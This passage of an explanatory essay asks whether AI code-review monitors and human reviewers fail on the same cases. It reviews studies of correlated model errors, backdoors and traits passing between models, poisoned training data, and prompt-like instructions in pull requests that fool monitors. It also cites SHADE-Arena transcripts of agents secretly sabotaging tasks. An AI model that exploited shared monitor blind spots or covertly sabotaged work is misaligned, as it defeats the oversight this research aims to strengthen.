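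*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study, covering twelve models and 224 programming problems. In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size, this rose to 72%. Changing the model made the most difference, changing the programming language made a little, and changing the prompt made almost none.

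In this study the stronger models had more distinctive failures and the weaker ones tended to fail alike, which conflicts with the results of Kim and Goel. It is hard to say which result would hold for monitors that read code, because writing a program differs from choosing among fixed answers and the two kinds of study also used different models.

### What a different model or company changes

Instead of running a second copy of the same monitor, a company can use another model from the same developer or one from a different developer. Several of these studies compare closely related models with more distantly related ones, as does *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops.

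| Study | What it measures | Closer relatives | More distant relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Of tasks that either agent failed, the share that both failed | 90% (same model); 74% (same company) | 79% (different company) |
| *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* | Pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 65% (same coding tool) | 55% (different tools) |
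| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the ideal gain from voting that was achieved (higher is better) | 24–27% (same model) | 44% (mixed models) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Error correlation, leading models | 0.40 (same company) | 0.42 (different companies) |
| Kohli | Error correlation | 0.44 (same family) | 0.39 (different families) |
| *SynthAVE* | Error correlation | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 (different families) |
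| Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) | Error correlation | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 (different families) |

Replacing a second copy of a model with a different model reduced the overlap for both Bhardwaj and Nogueira. Hossain and colleagues got mixed results when they ran five small models under two styles of prompt each. Two judges running the same model had less correlated errors than judges running different models on one dataset, but more correlated errors on another.

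Changing the company as well has a much less reliable effect. The first row's 74% for the same company and 79% for a different one are not a fair comparison, because the same-company replacement was a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers its percentage. On a measure that allows for different failure rates, Bhardwaj and colleagues could not distinguish the two replacements in the main experiment. They had predicted that a different company would reduce the overlap further, but reported that it did not do so consistently. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. *SynthAVE* shows the largest benefit from a different family, perhaps because some of its related judges are the same model with a different prompt.

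The last row comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the closest of these studies to two monitors checking the same change. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models the same true and false statements and counted how often both accepted a false one. They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets. To compare families, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements if they came from the same family and 8.9% if they did not. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families did slightly worse.

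The correlation between two monitors' errors can fall while their joint misses barely change, because joint misses also depend on each monitor's own miss rate. The covariance formula shows the size of each effect. Suppose each monitor accepts 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each monitor's miss rate to 15% lowers the total to 6.8%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore reduce joint misses more than using monitors from different families.

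Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off among leading judges. Small open models made the errors least correlated with a leading judge's (0.07), but they were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of the three leading judges was right on 93.3% of pairs, and adding the small models and three Gemini models lowered this to 91.5%. In Nogueira's study, too, groups of five programs from one model were more reliable than mixed groups (94% against 91%), even though voting improved their reliability less.

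Averages also hide a lot of variation. Across Gorbett's model pairs and datasets, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company can therefore learn little about its own pair of monitors from which model families they belong to.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The test gives both monitors a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both monitors accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. On three datasets, 8–37% of what two models' written answers jointly accepted was false, and the test proved at least 2–11% to be false. It can't detect a shared error when both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one. Better monitors contradict themselves less, so the test misses a larger fraction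 of the errors they share.

### Traits that pass through training data

All the results so far concern honest mistakes. Models of the same lineage could also inherit a tendency, such as letting certain changes through, even if it doesn't appear in the training data in a recognisable form.

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model was instructed to be obsessed with cats while continuing sequences of numbers. The numbers never mentioned cats, and someone checking them for signs of cats would have found nothing, but a "student" model trained on them sometimes came to share the obsession.

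Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Later experiments mostly agree:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated open models, and found no transfer in either direction.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.
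- *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The teacher was good at counting letters, and the student trained only on its answers to unrelated requests. A student with the same base model improved by 16.8 percentage points. A student with a different base did not improve.

A shared base model makes a very large difference here, unlike in the comparisons of ordinary errors. A company that trains its monitor on text from the agent it will check therefore has much more reason to worry if the two share a base model.

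However, hidden traits can sometimes pass between model families. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues saw some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models, and Draganov and colleagues showed that traits can pass between families when the training data is ordinary prose. Most real training data is more like prose than lists of numbers.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. And a student may not receive an exact copy of the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training at first has effects common to similar traits, and that these become more specific later. If this applied to monitors, two of them could inherit related weaknesses from one teacher without approving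 exactly the same changes.

Counting letters and a fondness for cats are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, can also pass to a student model. That finding is closer to the danger in a review pipeline, but it falls far short of showing that an agent and its monitor will cooperate on a flaw.

### Poisoned data in several models

Poisoned public data could compromise an agent and its monitor even if they have different base models because, unlike subliminal learning, it doesn't require a teacher that already has the trait.

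The studies that Ghanem cites support the separate steps of this argument. Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning web-scale training sets is practical at modest cost. Schuster and colleagues showed that a few planted files can steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. There is also evidence that common training data gives models common flaws without any attacker. An analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that every model made broadly the same errors.

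None of these studies trained both an agent and its monitor on the same poisoned dataset and counted how often the monitor passed what the agent had planted. Joint failure is a reasonable inference, but its rate is unknown. Two developers might filter the same data differently, or later training might weaken the planted behaviour in only one of the models, and either could make joint failure less likely. But a monitor might pass the insecure pattern without having learned the trigger, if the poisoned data has trained it to treat that pattern as normal.

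### Attacks that work on more than one model

Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer more readily between models that share structure. Ghanem therefore lists such attacks under shared lineage, together with near-identical errors. A different lineage should lower the risk but does not remove it.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that one hostile prompt could make every agent in a group fail at once, and that their unanimous verdict would look to an operator like the system working as intended. The evidence accompanying this argument is Kim's study of ordinary errors, which did not involve an attacker.

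Individual monitors look fragile enough for the concern to be real. Ghanem cites Ullah and colleagues, who made small changes to code that should not have affected a security verdict. GPT-4 changed its answer in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases, depending on the change. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the result does not show whether the same edit would have changed a second model's verdict in the same direction.

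Monitors from different companies can still be open to the same attack if they run inside the same software, read the same instruction file or retrieve the same documents. Ghanem treats this shared context as a source of joint failure separate from ancestry, because a weakness in it recurs in every role that uses it. In the example pipeline, a pull request that rewrites the review instructions would affect any monitor that reads them. Replacing the model would help only if the new one were better at ignoring such instructions.

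### From ordinary errors to compromise

Results on hidden traits suggest that the correlation between two monitors' ordinary errors is a poor estimate of the chance that they share a compromise. For leading judges, ordinary errors overlapped as much between companies as within one. If compromise followed the same pattern, a monitor from another company would be no safer. But hidden traits passed strongly between models with a common base and weakly, or not at all, between most others. This suggests that using a different base could remove much of one kind of compromise while doing little about ordinary errors. Models with different bases may still share poisoned public data.

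So we can't tell whether the earlier illustration, in which a monitor of another lineage shared the compromise half the time, was pessimistic or optimistic. The right figure depends on how the compromise arose, and none of these studies provides it. Ghanem likewise says that in software security, no one has yet directly measured joint failure across models that write, defend and test the same code.

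Researchers could measure shared failures directly in a laboratory by planting a harmless trigger in a base model, then building an agent and several monitors from it. They would add monitors from other lineages and record which monitors approve the agent's changes when those changes contain the trigger. For models already on the market, Ghanem suggests planting recognisable test items, or canaries, in public sources and checking which models have absorbed them. If two monitors recognise the same canary, they draw on a common source that an attacker could also use. A company would then know that the monitors share an exposure, but not whether anyone had exploited it.

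## Do people and AI systems miss the same things?

A second AI monitor often repeats the first one's mistakes, even when it comes from another company. A human reviewer is worth adding if people make different mistakes. The overlap between human and AI mistakes varies by task and, in image recognition, by year. In 2020, people and image-recognition networks shared hardly more errors than chance would produce. By 2026, a few leading models shared as many errors with people as people share with one another, at least on one test. In one set of bowel endoscopy readings, doctors and an AI system were both wrong about twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

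A fair test needs people and AI systems to judge the same cases separately, because a reviewer who has seen the AI's verdict may copy its errors.

### Error consistency

Vision researchers have measured this kind of overlap for years to learn whether neural networks see as people do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, a measure that compares two observers trial by trial, in *Beyond accuracy*. Like CAPA, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. But it counts two observers as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

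Suppose one observer is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. They would agree on 74% of trials by chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 87%, their error consistency is (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.5. Independent observers score 0, and observers who err on exactly the same trials score 1.

For two checkers with the same accuracy, a little algebra turns the score into the catch rate on missed cases, if we treat every error as a miss:

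catch rate on missed cases = accuracy × (1 − error consistency)

With an error consistency of 0.5, two checkers who are each right 90% of the time catch only 45% of each other's misses.

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 standard networks trained on the same large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

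On these mixed pictures, two people had an error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored only 0.07 with people but 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-S was no more consistent with people than ResNet-50 was. Despite eight years of rising accuracy, neither was more consistent with people than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

In 2020, then, a person would have made a much better second checker than another network. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that the similarity between networks limits how much reliability can be gained by combining several of them.

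### What has changed since 2020

Image models now learn from huge numbers of web pictures, and many outperform people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on pictures with six artificial distortions unlikely to appear in the models' training data, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of smaller, unrelated pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, but error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as for older models. Li and colleagues concluded that the models had improved without becoming more human-like.

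Part of the remaining difference comes from the design of the experiments. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that people who see a picture for a fifth of a second take in little fine detail, whereas the models receive all of it. Blurring the pictures raised a strong open model's score with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average.

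People and models made different mistakes partly because they could see different information. This is encouraging, since a company designing a review process can choose what information to give its reviewers. But a person who reads only what the monitor reads may share more of its mistakes than expected.

| Pair | Error consistency | Misses caught if both were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.71 | 26% |
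| Network and person (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.07 | 84% |
| Two people (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.33 | 60% |
| Strong model and person (Wolff and colleagues) | 0.28 | 65% |
| Same model with blurred pictures, and person (Wolff and colleagues) | 0.37 | 57% |
| Two people (Wolff and colleagues) | 0.43 | 51% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the viewers in these experiments were far less than 90% accurate. The two studies also used different mixes of pictures, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.28 isn't due only to the change in models.

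*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), the most recent comparison, showed 80 silhouettes to 45 models and compared the results with recorded answers from ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were about as consistent with people as people were with each other. The other thirty were less consistent with people, but the typical one still reached 78% of the level between people.

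Silhouettes are a favourable test for finding overlap, because the 2020 networks already came closest to people on them. Eighty pictures is also a small sample for a noisy measure. *Beyond accuracy* gave methods for estimating the noise, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is devoted to the problem. Even so, on this task a typical accurate model now shares much of the error pattern that two people share, which was not true in 2020.

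A low error consistency score also doesn't mean that people would catch a very accurate model's errors. Wolff and colleagues show that as a model's accuracy on their benchmark approaches 100%, its error consistency with people has to approach 0, because it has almost no errors left to share. People could still miss every one of the few cases that such a model misses.

### Pictures made to fool machines

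An attacker can slightly alter a picture's pixels so that a neural network mistakes a bear for a truck. Such alterations often fool other networks too, including ones with a different design or training data. Researchers long assumed that these alterations did not affect people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image alterations that fool neural networks also fool people, using 38 participants. They designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitated the blur of the eye. Participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but removed most of its effect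 on networks.

The alterations did increase people's errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over the control for 38 people under the same design.

Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, had no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The picture might show something else entirely, so neither answer conflicted with its real subject. People tended to choose the version that networks would also choose, with a bias of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. No pixel differed from the original by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255.

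People and networks share some of this weakness, but the kind of alteration that reverses a network's answer changes a person's only slightly, and only when the question gives the person little other information to use. A human reviewer would be a good defence against this kind of attack.

Psychologists disagree about how much the shared weakness reveals. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of fooling image, and suggests that people and machines attend to similar features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and that their agreement with networks fell to near chance under tighter controls. The disagreement matters less for a review process, because someone who can predict how a machine will go wrong is not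 fooled by the picture and may be able to warn others.

These results may not extend to attacks on AI monitors that read text, because people can read that text too, unlike pixel noise. A reviewer may believe a code comment claiming that the security team has approved the change.

### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Medicine is a closer parallel to professional review. Campagner and colleagues collected seven clinical studies in which doctors recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI system's answer, so the answer could not have influenced that first diagnosis.

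Only two of the seven studies used a real AI system. In the other five, the researchers simulated one, so the overlap between its errors and the doctors' depended on how they built the simulation.

In the larger of the two real comparisons, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. The doctors were wrong in 23% of about 10,600 judgements and the AI system in 27%. Both were wrong 13% of the time, compared with the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 2.1. The doctors erred in 14% of their judgements when the AI system was right and 48% when it was wrong. They therefore caught only 52% of its errors, about the same as random guessing would on a yes-or-no question.

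The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found the same average correlation between pairs of AI models from the same family, though on a very different task.

In the second comparison, by contrast, orthopaedic surgeons looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, and the ratio was 1.0, as it would be if their errors and the AI system's were independent. The surgeons caught 78% of the system's errors, almost the same as their overall accuracy. But the study used only 12 X-rays, and its published counts don't quite fit its design. They add up to 288 judgements, while seven surgeons reading each X-ray once would have made 84. The endoscopy result deserves more weight, although it too depends on one AI system's errors on one set of clips.

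A related question is whether doctors fail together in the same way as models. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study that compared three models and two board-certified dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. It measured how often the models were all correct or all wrong on the same picture. On darker skin, the models shared an outcome more often than independent models would, and on lighter skin slightly less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones.

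This suggests, but doesn't establish, that a dermatologist could help where the models fail as a group. The researchers compared models only with other models and doctors only with other doctors, so we can't tell how many lesions both groups misjudged. Two dermatologists are also too few to represent the profession.

The same project examined nine commercial AI systems for recognising text, images and speech, using data from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, it did so mostly on cases that other systems already handled correctly. The cases that all the systems got wrong tended to remain, so a human checker would have to be good at those.

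### Why people and models might share errors

Radpour argues that human and AI errors have entirely different causes. People get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency and grow used to small rule violations, while language models do not.

The argument works well for some human errors. A lapse of attention can happen on any case, so it lowers a reviewer's catch rate about equally on changes that the monitor caught and changes that it missed. Wolff and colleagues expect random slips of this kind to make up most of the errors people make once they have enough time to look at a picture properly.

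Errors of knowledge, unlike random slips, fall on particular cases. An endoscopist who has wrongly learned that a certain pattern is harmless will misjudge every lesion that shows it, and an AI system may have learned the same mistake from doctors' labels. The endoscopists' errors were concentrated on the clips that the machine got wrong, which random slips alone could not produce.

Language models can make the same errors as people because they learn from text and code that people wrote. For example, an engineer who learned from the same public code as a monitor may also see nothing wrong with a session that stays active after a password change.

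Vision research provides a little indirect evidence that learning from human descriptions makes a model err more like a person. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures to their captions, was almost as consistent with people as people were with each other. BEiT and MAE, which learned by predicting hidden parts of pictures, scored lowest among models of their type. But captions can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP also learned from pictures with captions, yet it was more accurate than people and shared little of their error pattern.

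People and machines can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they face the same world. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect of altered pictures on people to statistical regularities in natural images that both people and neural networks are sensitive to. Programming problems may also lead both to similar errors. When AI agents repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment some forty years after the original students, both groups wrote programs with common faults in the geometry of three points.

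Finally, the same team may shape both checks. Suppose the engineers who write a monitor's review instructions also approve the merges. If it has never occurred to them that a password reset should end a session, the instructions won't mention it and the engineers won't look for it. Replacing the model or adding another engineer from the same team would not help.

### Factual questions and agent transcripts

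*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks closer to the work of reviewing AI agents. The researchers gave questions from nine sources to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and to 420 people recruited online. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to graduate-level science, and three of the sources consisted of transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone.

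The people did not see GPT-5-mini's answers, but they could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Some of their judgements may therefore have been less independent than the design suggests.

Xu and colleagues excluded one source on which the model was nearly perfect and reported results for 952 questions from the other eight. The model was right on 69% of these questions, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 50%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so the raters caught 29% of the model's errors, well below their overall accuracy.

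The model and the raters were both wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent. About half of that gap exists because some sources were hard for everyone. For example, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the model scored 19% and the raters 12.5%. If we calculate the overlap expected within each source and then combine the results, the expected overlap rises from 16% to 19%, which leaves a fairly modest excess of about 3 percentage points.

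The results for individual sources vary much more. The table below sets some of them beside the two medical comparisons.

| Task | People's accuracy | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Coincident-failure ratio | AI errors that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel lesions (Campagner and colleagues) | 77% | 13% | 6.3% | 2.1 | 52% |
| Spinal X-rays (Campagner and colleagues) | 79% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 1.0 | 78% |
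| Factual questions (Xu and colleagues) | 69% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 1.6 | 50% |
| Agent transcripts (Xu and colleagues) | 42% | about 20% | 24% | about 0.8 | about half |
| All eight sources (Xu and colleagues) | 50% | 22% | 16% | 1.4 | 29% |

On the factual questions, the raters corrected the model 12 times, always on questions that a single web search could answer. The model did better on questions that required several facts in sequence, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. The raters could look things up, while the model apparently answered from memory. As with the blurred pictures, at least some of the diversity came from having different information, and a model with a search engine might have caught the same errors.

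The agent transcripts have the lowest overlap in the table. They come from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent does an ordinary job, such as booking travel or managing accounts, and may also secretly pursue a harmful goal. Xu and colleagues removed the agent's private reasoning from the transcripts and asked whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. The raters tended to notice actions that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media. The model was better at noticing sabotage within routine operations, such as allocating money in a way that didn't match the instructions.

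A second set of transcripts, in which an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a suspicious link, run some code or reveal a researcher's email address, showed a similar division. People caught attempts to get the email address that the model missed, and the model caught suspicious links that people missed. Xu and colleagues report almost no overlap between the two sets of errors. But there were only 60 transcripts, and people and the model were each more than 80% accurate, so even independent errors would have overlapped on only about two transcripts.

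On SHADE-Arena, the raters and the model disagreed about 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues see this as a great opportunity to combine them. I am more cautious, because the raters were right on only 42% of the transcripts, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

The raters corrected about half of the model's errors and rejected about two-thirds of its correct verdicts. A coin toss would have corrected about as many errors and rejected only half of the correct verdicts.

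Disagreement of this kind is useful only if something indicates which answer to trust. Across the three deception sources, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between the model and the raters on all 952 questions, the best method raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, compared with 8.9 points if every choice had been perfect.

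These raters had no special expertise, and the sample included only 64 SHADE-Arena transcripts. An experienced engineer would probably recognise more of the sabotage, but might not catch a larger share of what the monitor misses. The endoscopists were specialists who were right about 77% of the clips, and they too caught only about half of the machine's errors.

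## What happens when the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first?

In most of the comparisons so far, people judged each case without seeing the AI's answer. The merge reviewer in the example pipeline usually sees it. By the time they open the pull request, the review monitor has either commented or found nothing to report, and either result can change how they read the code. They may then catch fewer of the cases the monitor missed than they would if they worked alone.

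Much of the best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening, where radiologists have since 1998 been able to use programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays. Researchers can give the same X-rays to readers with and without the marks, and later tests show which patients had cancer.

### A reader and a machine as one system

Strigini and colleagues modelled the radiologist (the "reader") and the marking program as one system, in which the reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Their equations cover only patients who have cancer, so the system fails when the reader does not recall the patient.

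The design of these programs assumes that readers first examine the X-ray alone, then look at the marks and reconsider. If they do, reader and program search separately, and a suspicious area escapes attention only if both overlook it. The reader alone then judges what the area means. The chance of failure is

P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

The covariance formula gives the first of these two terms.

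Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers really work like this. Noticing something and judging it may not be separate steps, and a reader may judge a feature differently if the program pointed it out. It is also quicker to look at the X-ray and the marks together. They therefore proposed a more general formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

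This makes no assumption about how the machine affects the reader, because any influence appears in the two conditional probabilities. One of them, P(human fails | machine fails), is one minus the catch rate on missed cases.

For each type of case x, they then defined an index of how closely the reader's results follow the machine's:

t(x) = P(human fails | machine fails) − P(human fails | machine succeeds)

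If t(x) is 0, the reader does equally well whether or not the machine fails. If it is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right, so provides no check on it.

In their made-up but realistic example, the machine misses 41% of difficult cancers. Readers miss 90% of the difficult cancers the machine missed and 40% of those it marked, so t, the difference between these two rates, is 0.5. For easy cancers, t is 0.04. If 10% of cancers are difficult, readers catch 81% of all cancers but, by my calculation, only about 54% of the ones the machine missed.

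A high t does not prove that readers copy the machine, because the "difficult" group may include cancers that nobody could see. Readers and the machine would both miss those even if neither influenced the other. To measure the machine's influence, researchers have to show the same cases to readers without the machine's output.

### Twenty readers with prompts and nineteen without

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made that comparison in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, though they had not originally planned to. An earlier British trial had found that a commercial marking program made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy. The program had missed too few cancers in that trial to show how readers respond to its misses, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer.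 Of those 30, the program had marked 10 correctly, marked the wrong place on 11, and placed no marks on 9.

Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the program's marks. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using the program in the trial. To find out whether the cases were simply harder, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

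| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were harder than usual, since the readers without the program recalled only 68% of the cancers. But the gap between the groups was widest where the program had marked nothing. Readers without it caught 46% of those cancers, compared with 21% for readers with it.

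Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers reviewed all thirty, knowing where each cancer was, and Alberdi and colleagues used their answers to identify six that were probably undetectable. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the program and 54% without it. The difference was still highly statistically significant, but it could depend a good deal on the particular cases because only five unmarked cancers remained.

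A bigger weakness is that Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because the second study was a response to the first. The groups had similar experience, but twelve of the twenty readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the nineteen without it.

The table also suggests that the readers without the program were more inclined to recall patients in general, since they recalled more of the correctly marked cancers and more healthy women too. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers roughly measures this tendency, about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers could be due to the missing marks. But the correct marks should have helped the group that saw them, so the difference in general tendency may be larger than nine points, and the effect of the missing marks smaller than 16.

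Alberdi and colleagues were cautious about applying the result to hospitals. Half the patients in the set had cancer, whereas fewer than 1% do in real screening, and the program missed two-thirds of the cancers, about twice its usual share in the trial. They could not exclude the possibility that the effect was an artefact of the experiment. (They did point out that both groups saw the same cases, so the high rate of cancer is unlikely to explain the difference between them.)

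Other comparisons avoid the allocation problem by using the same readers in both conditions. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe one in their handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*. They re-analysed the original British trial, in which 50 readers had seen every case both with and without the program, and used 5,839 of the readers' reports to work out which features each reader had noticed. Readers were less likely to notice an unmarked cancer, or to consider it malignant, when using the program. The chapter also cites Taplin and colleagues, who had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice and found a similar effect for visible tumours that the program had not marked. So I think the effect is real, though its size in the 2004 study is uncertain.

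### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which Mosier and colleagues distinguished in a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as sending home a patient whose cancer the machine didn't mark. An error of commission is following the machine's advice when it is wrong, such as recalling a healthy patient because of a false mark.

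In the example pipeline, a reviewer who approved the login change because the review monitor hadn't flagged it would be making an error of omission. A reviewer who asked the agent to "fix" correct code because the monitor had flagged it would be making an error of commission. Errors of commission can do harm, but errors of omission defeat the purpose of a human backup, because the monitors raise no alarm about the cases they miss.

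Inattention probably explains only some of these errors. Skitka and colleagues gave students a monitoring task with an imperfect automated aid and told them that their other instruments were completely reliable. Many students followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it.

But relying on a missing mark can also be reasonable. The program in the British studies marked most healthy patients, so an X-ray without marks was a fairly good sign that the patient was healthy. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had only one or two unmarked cancers, along with six to eleven unmarked healthy patients. In the 2004 set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers did not tell readers that the program would do worse, and some apparently didn't notice. Only ten readers answered the questionnaire afterwards, but five of them thought the marks had been *more* useful than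 in the trial, because fewer of them were distracting.

A similar shift could mislead a merge reviewer. If the review monitor has been reliable for a year, the lack of a flag is good evidence that a code change is safe. If an attacker then finds a change that the monitor always passes, the lack of a flag is no evidence that this change is safe, but the reviewer has no way of knowing that.

Readers can also use the program's marks to help decide what a feature means, although the designers intended the marks only to draw attention to it. One reader, whom Hartswood and colleagues recorded at work, said, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Other readers took the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall someone whose X-ray had already worried them.

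Alberdi and colleagues had instructed their readers to examine the films before looking at the program's output, but the problem still appeared. One reason may be that readers recorded their findings on a printout that already showed the program's marks. The handbook chapter suggests a subtler reason, which is that a reader who knows marks are coming may let a doubtful case through on the first look, expecting the program to flag it if it matters. If no mark appears, the reader has no reason to reconsider. The reader has then followed the procedure and never changed a decision because of the program, but the result still depends on the program. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, asking people to judge first may not be enough to keep them independent.

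### Experts are not immune

A company's best engineers may be more prone to these effects than their colleagues. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found signs of this pattern among the readers in the original trial. They scored each of the 50 readers on how well they distinguished cancers from healthy cases without the program, and counted a cancer as difficult if at least half the readers had missed it unaided.

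With the program, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six strongest readers caught 40% of the 15 difficult cancers without the program but only about 26% with it, a drop of 14.5 points. The other readers had caught 29% of the difficult cancers unaided, so the strongest readers lost their advantage when they used the program. These opposite effects may be why the original trial found no significant difference on average.

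The result for the strongest readers is fragile. There were only six of them, the 95% confidence interval for their loss runs from 3 to 26 points, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. Readers picked for doing well on one set of readings are also likely to do a little worse on the next, though Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence. They also checked whether the loss was concentrated on cancers that the program had marked wrongly. They found no significant effect in that smaller group, although we would most expect to see one there.

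Still, the pattern is plausible, because weaker readers would have missed most difficult cancers anyway, so their detection rate had less room to fall. The program was also little help on those cancers, correctly marking only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. Outside medicine, Galletta and colleagues found that when spelling and grammar software failed to flag an error, it hurt skilled writers more than less skilled ones.

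Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also linked complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, to having other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Most engineers who review code between their other duties work under these conditions.

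### Suggestions from a language model

A marking program from the 1990s can only show the reviewer where to look, whereas a language model can propose an answer and explain it. This gives the reviewer more to check, but also more that could mislead them.

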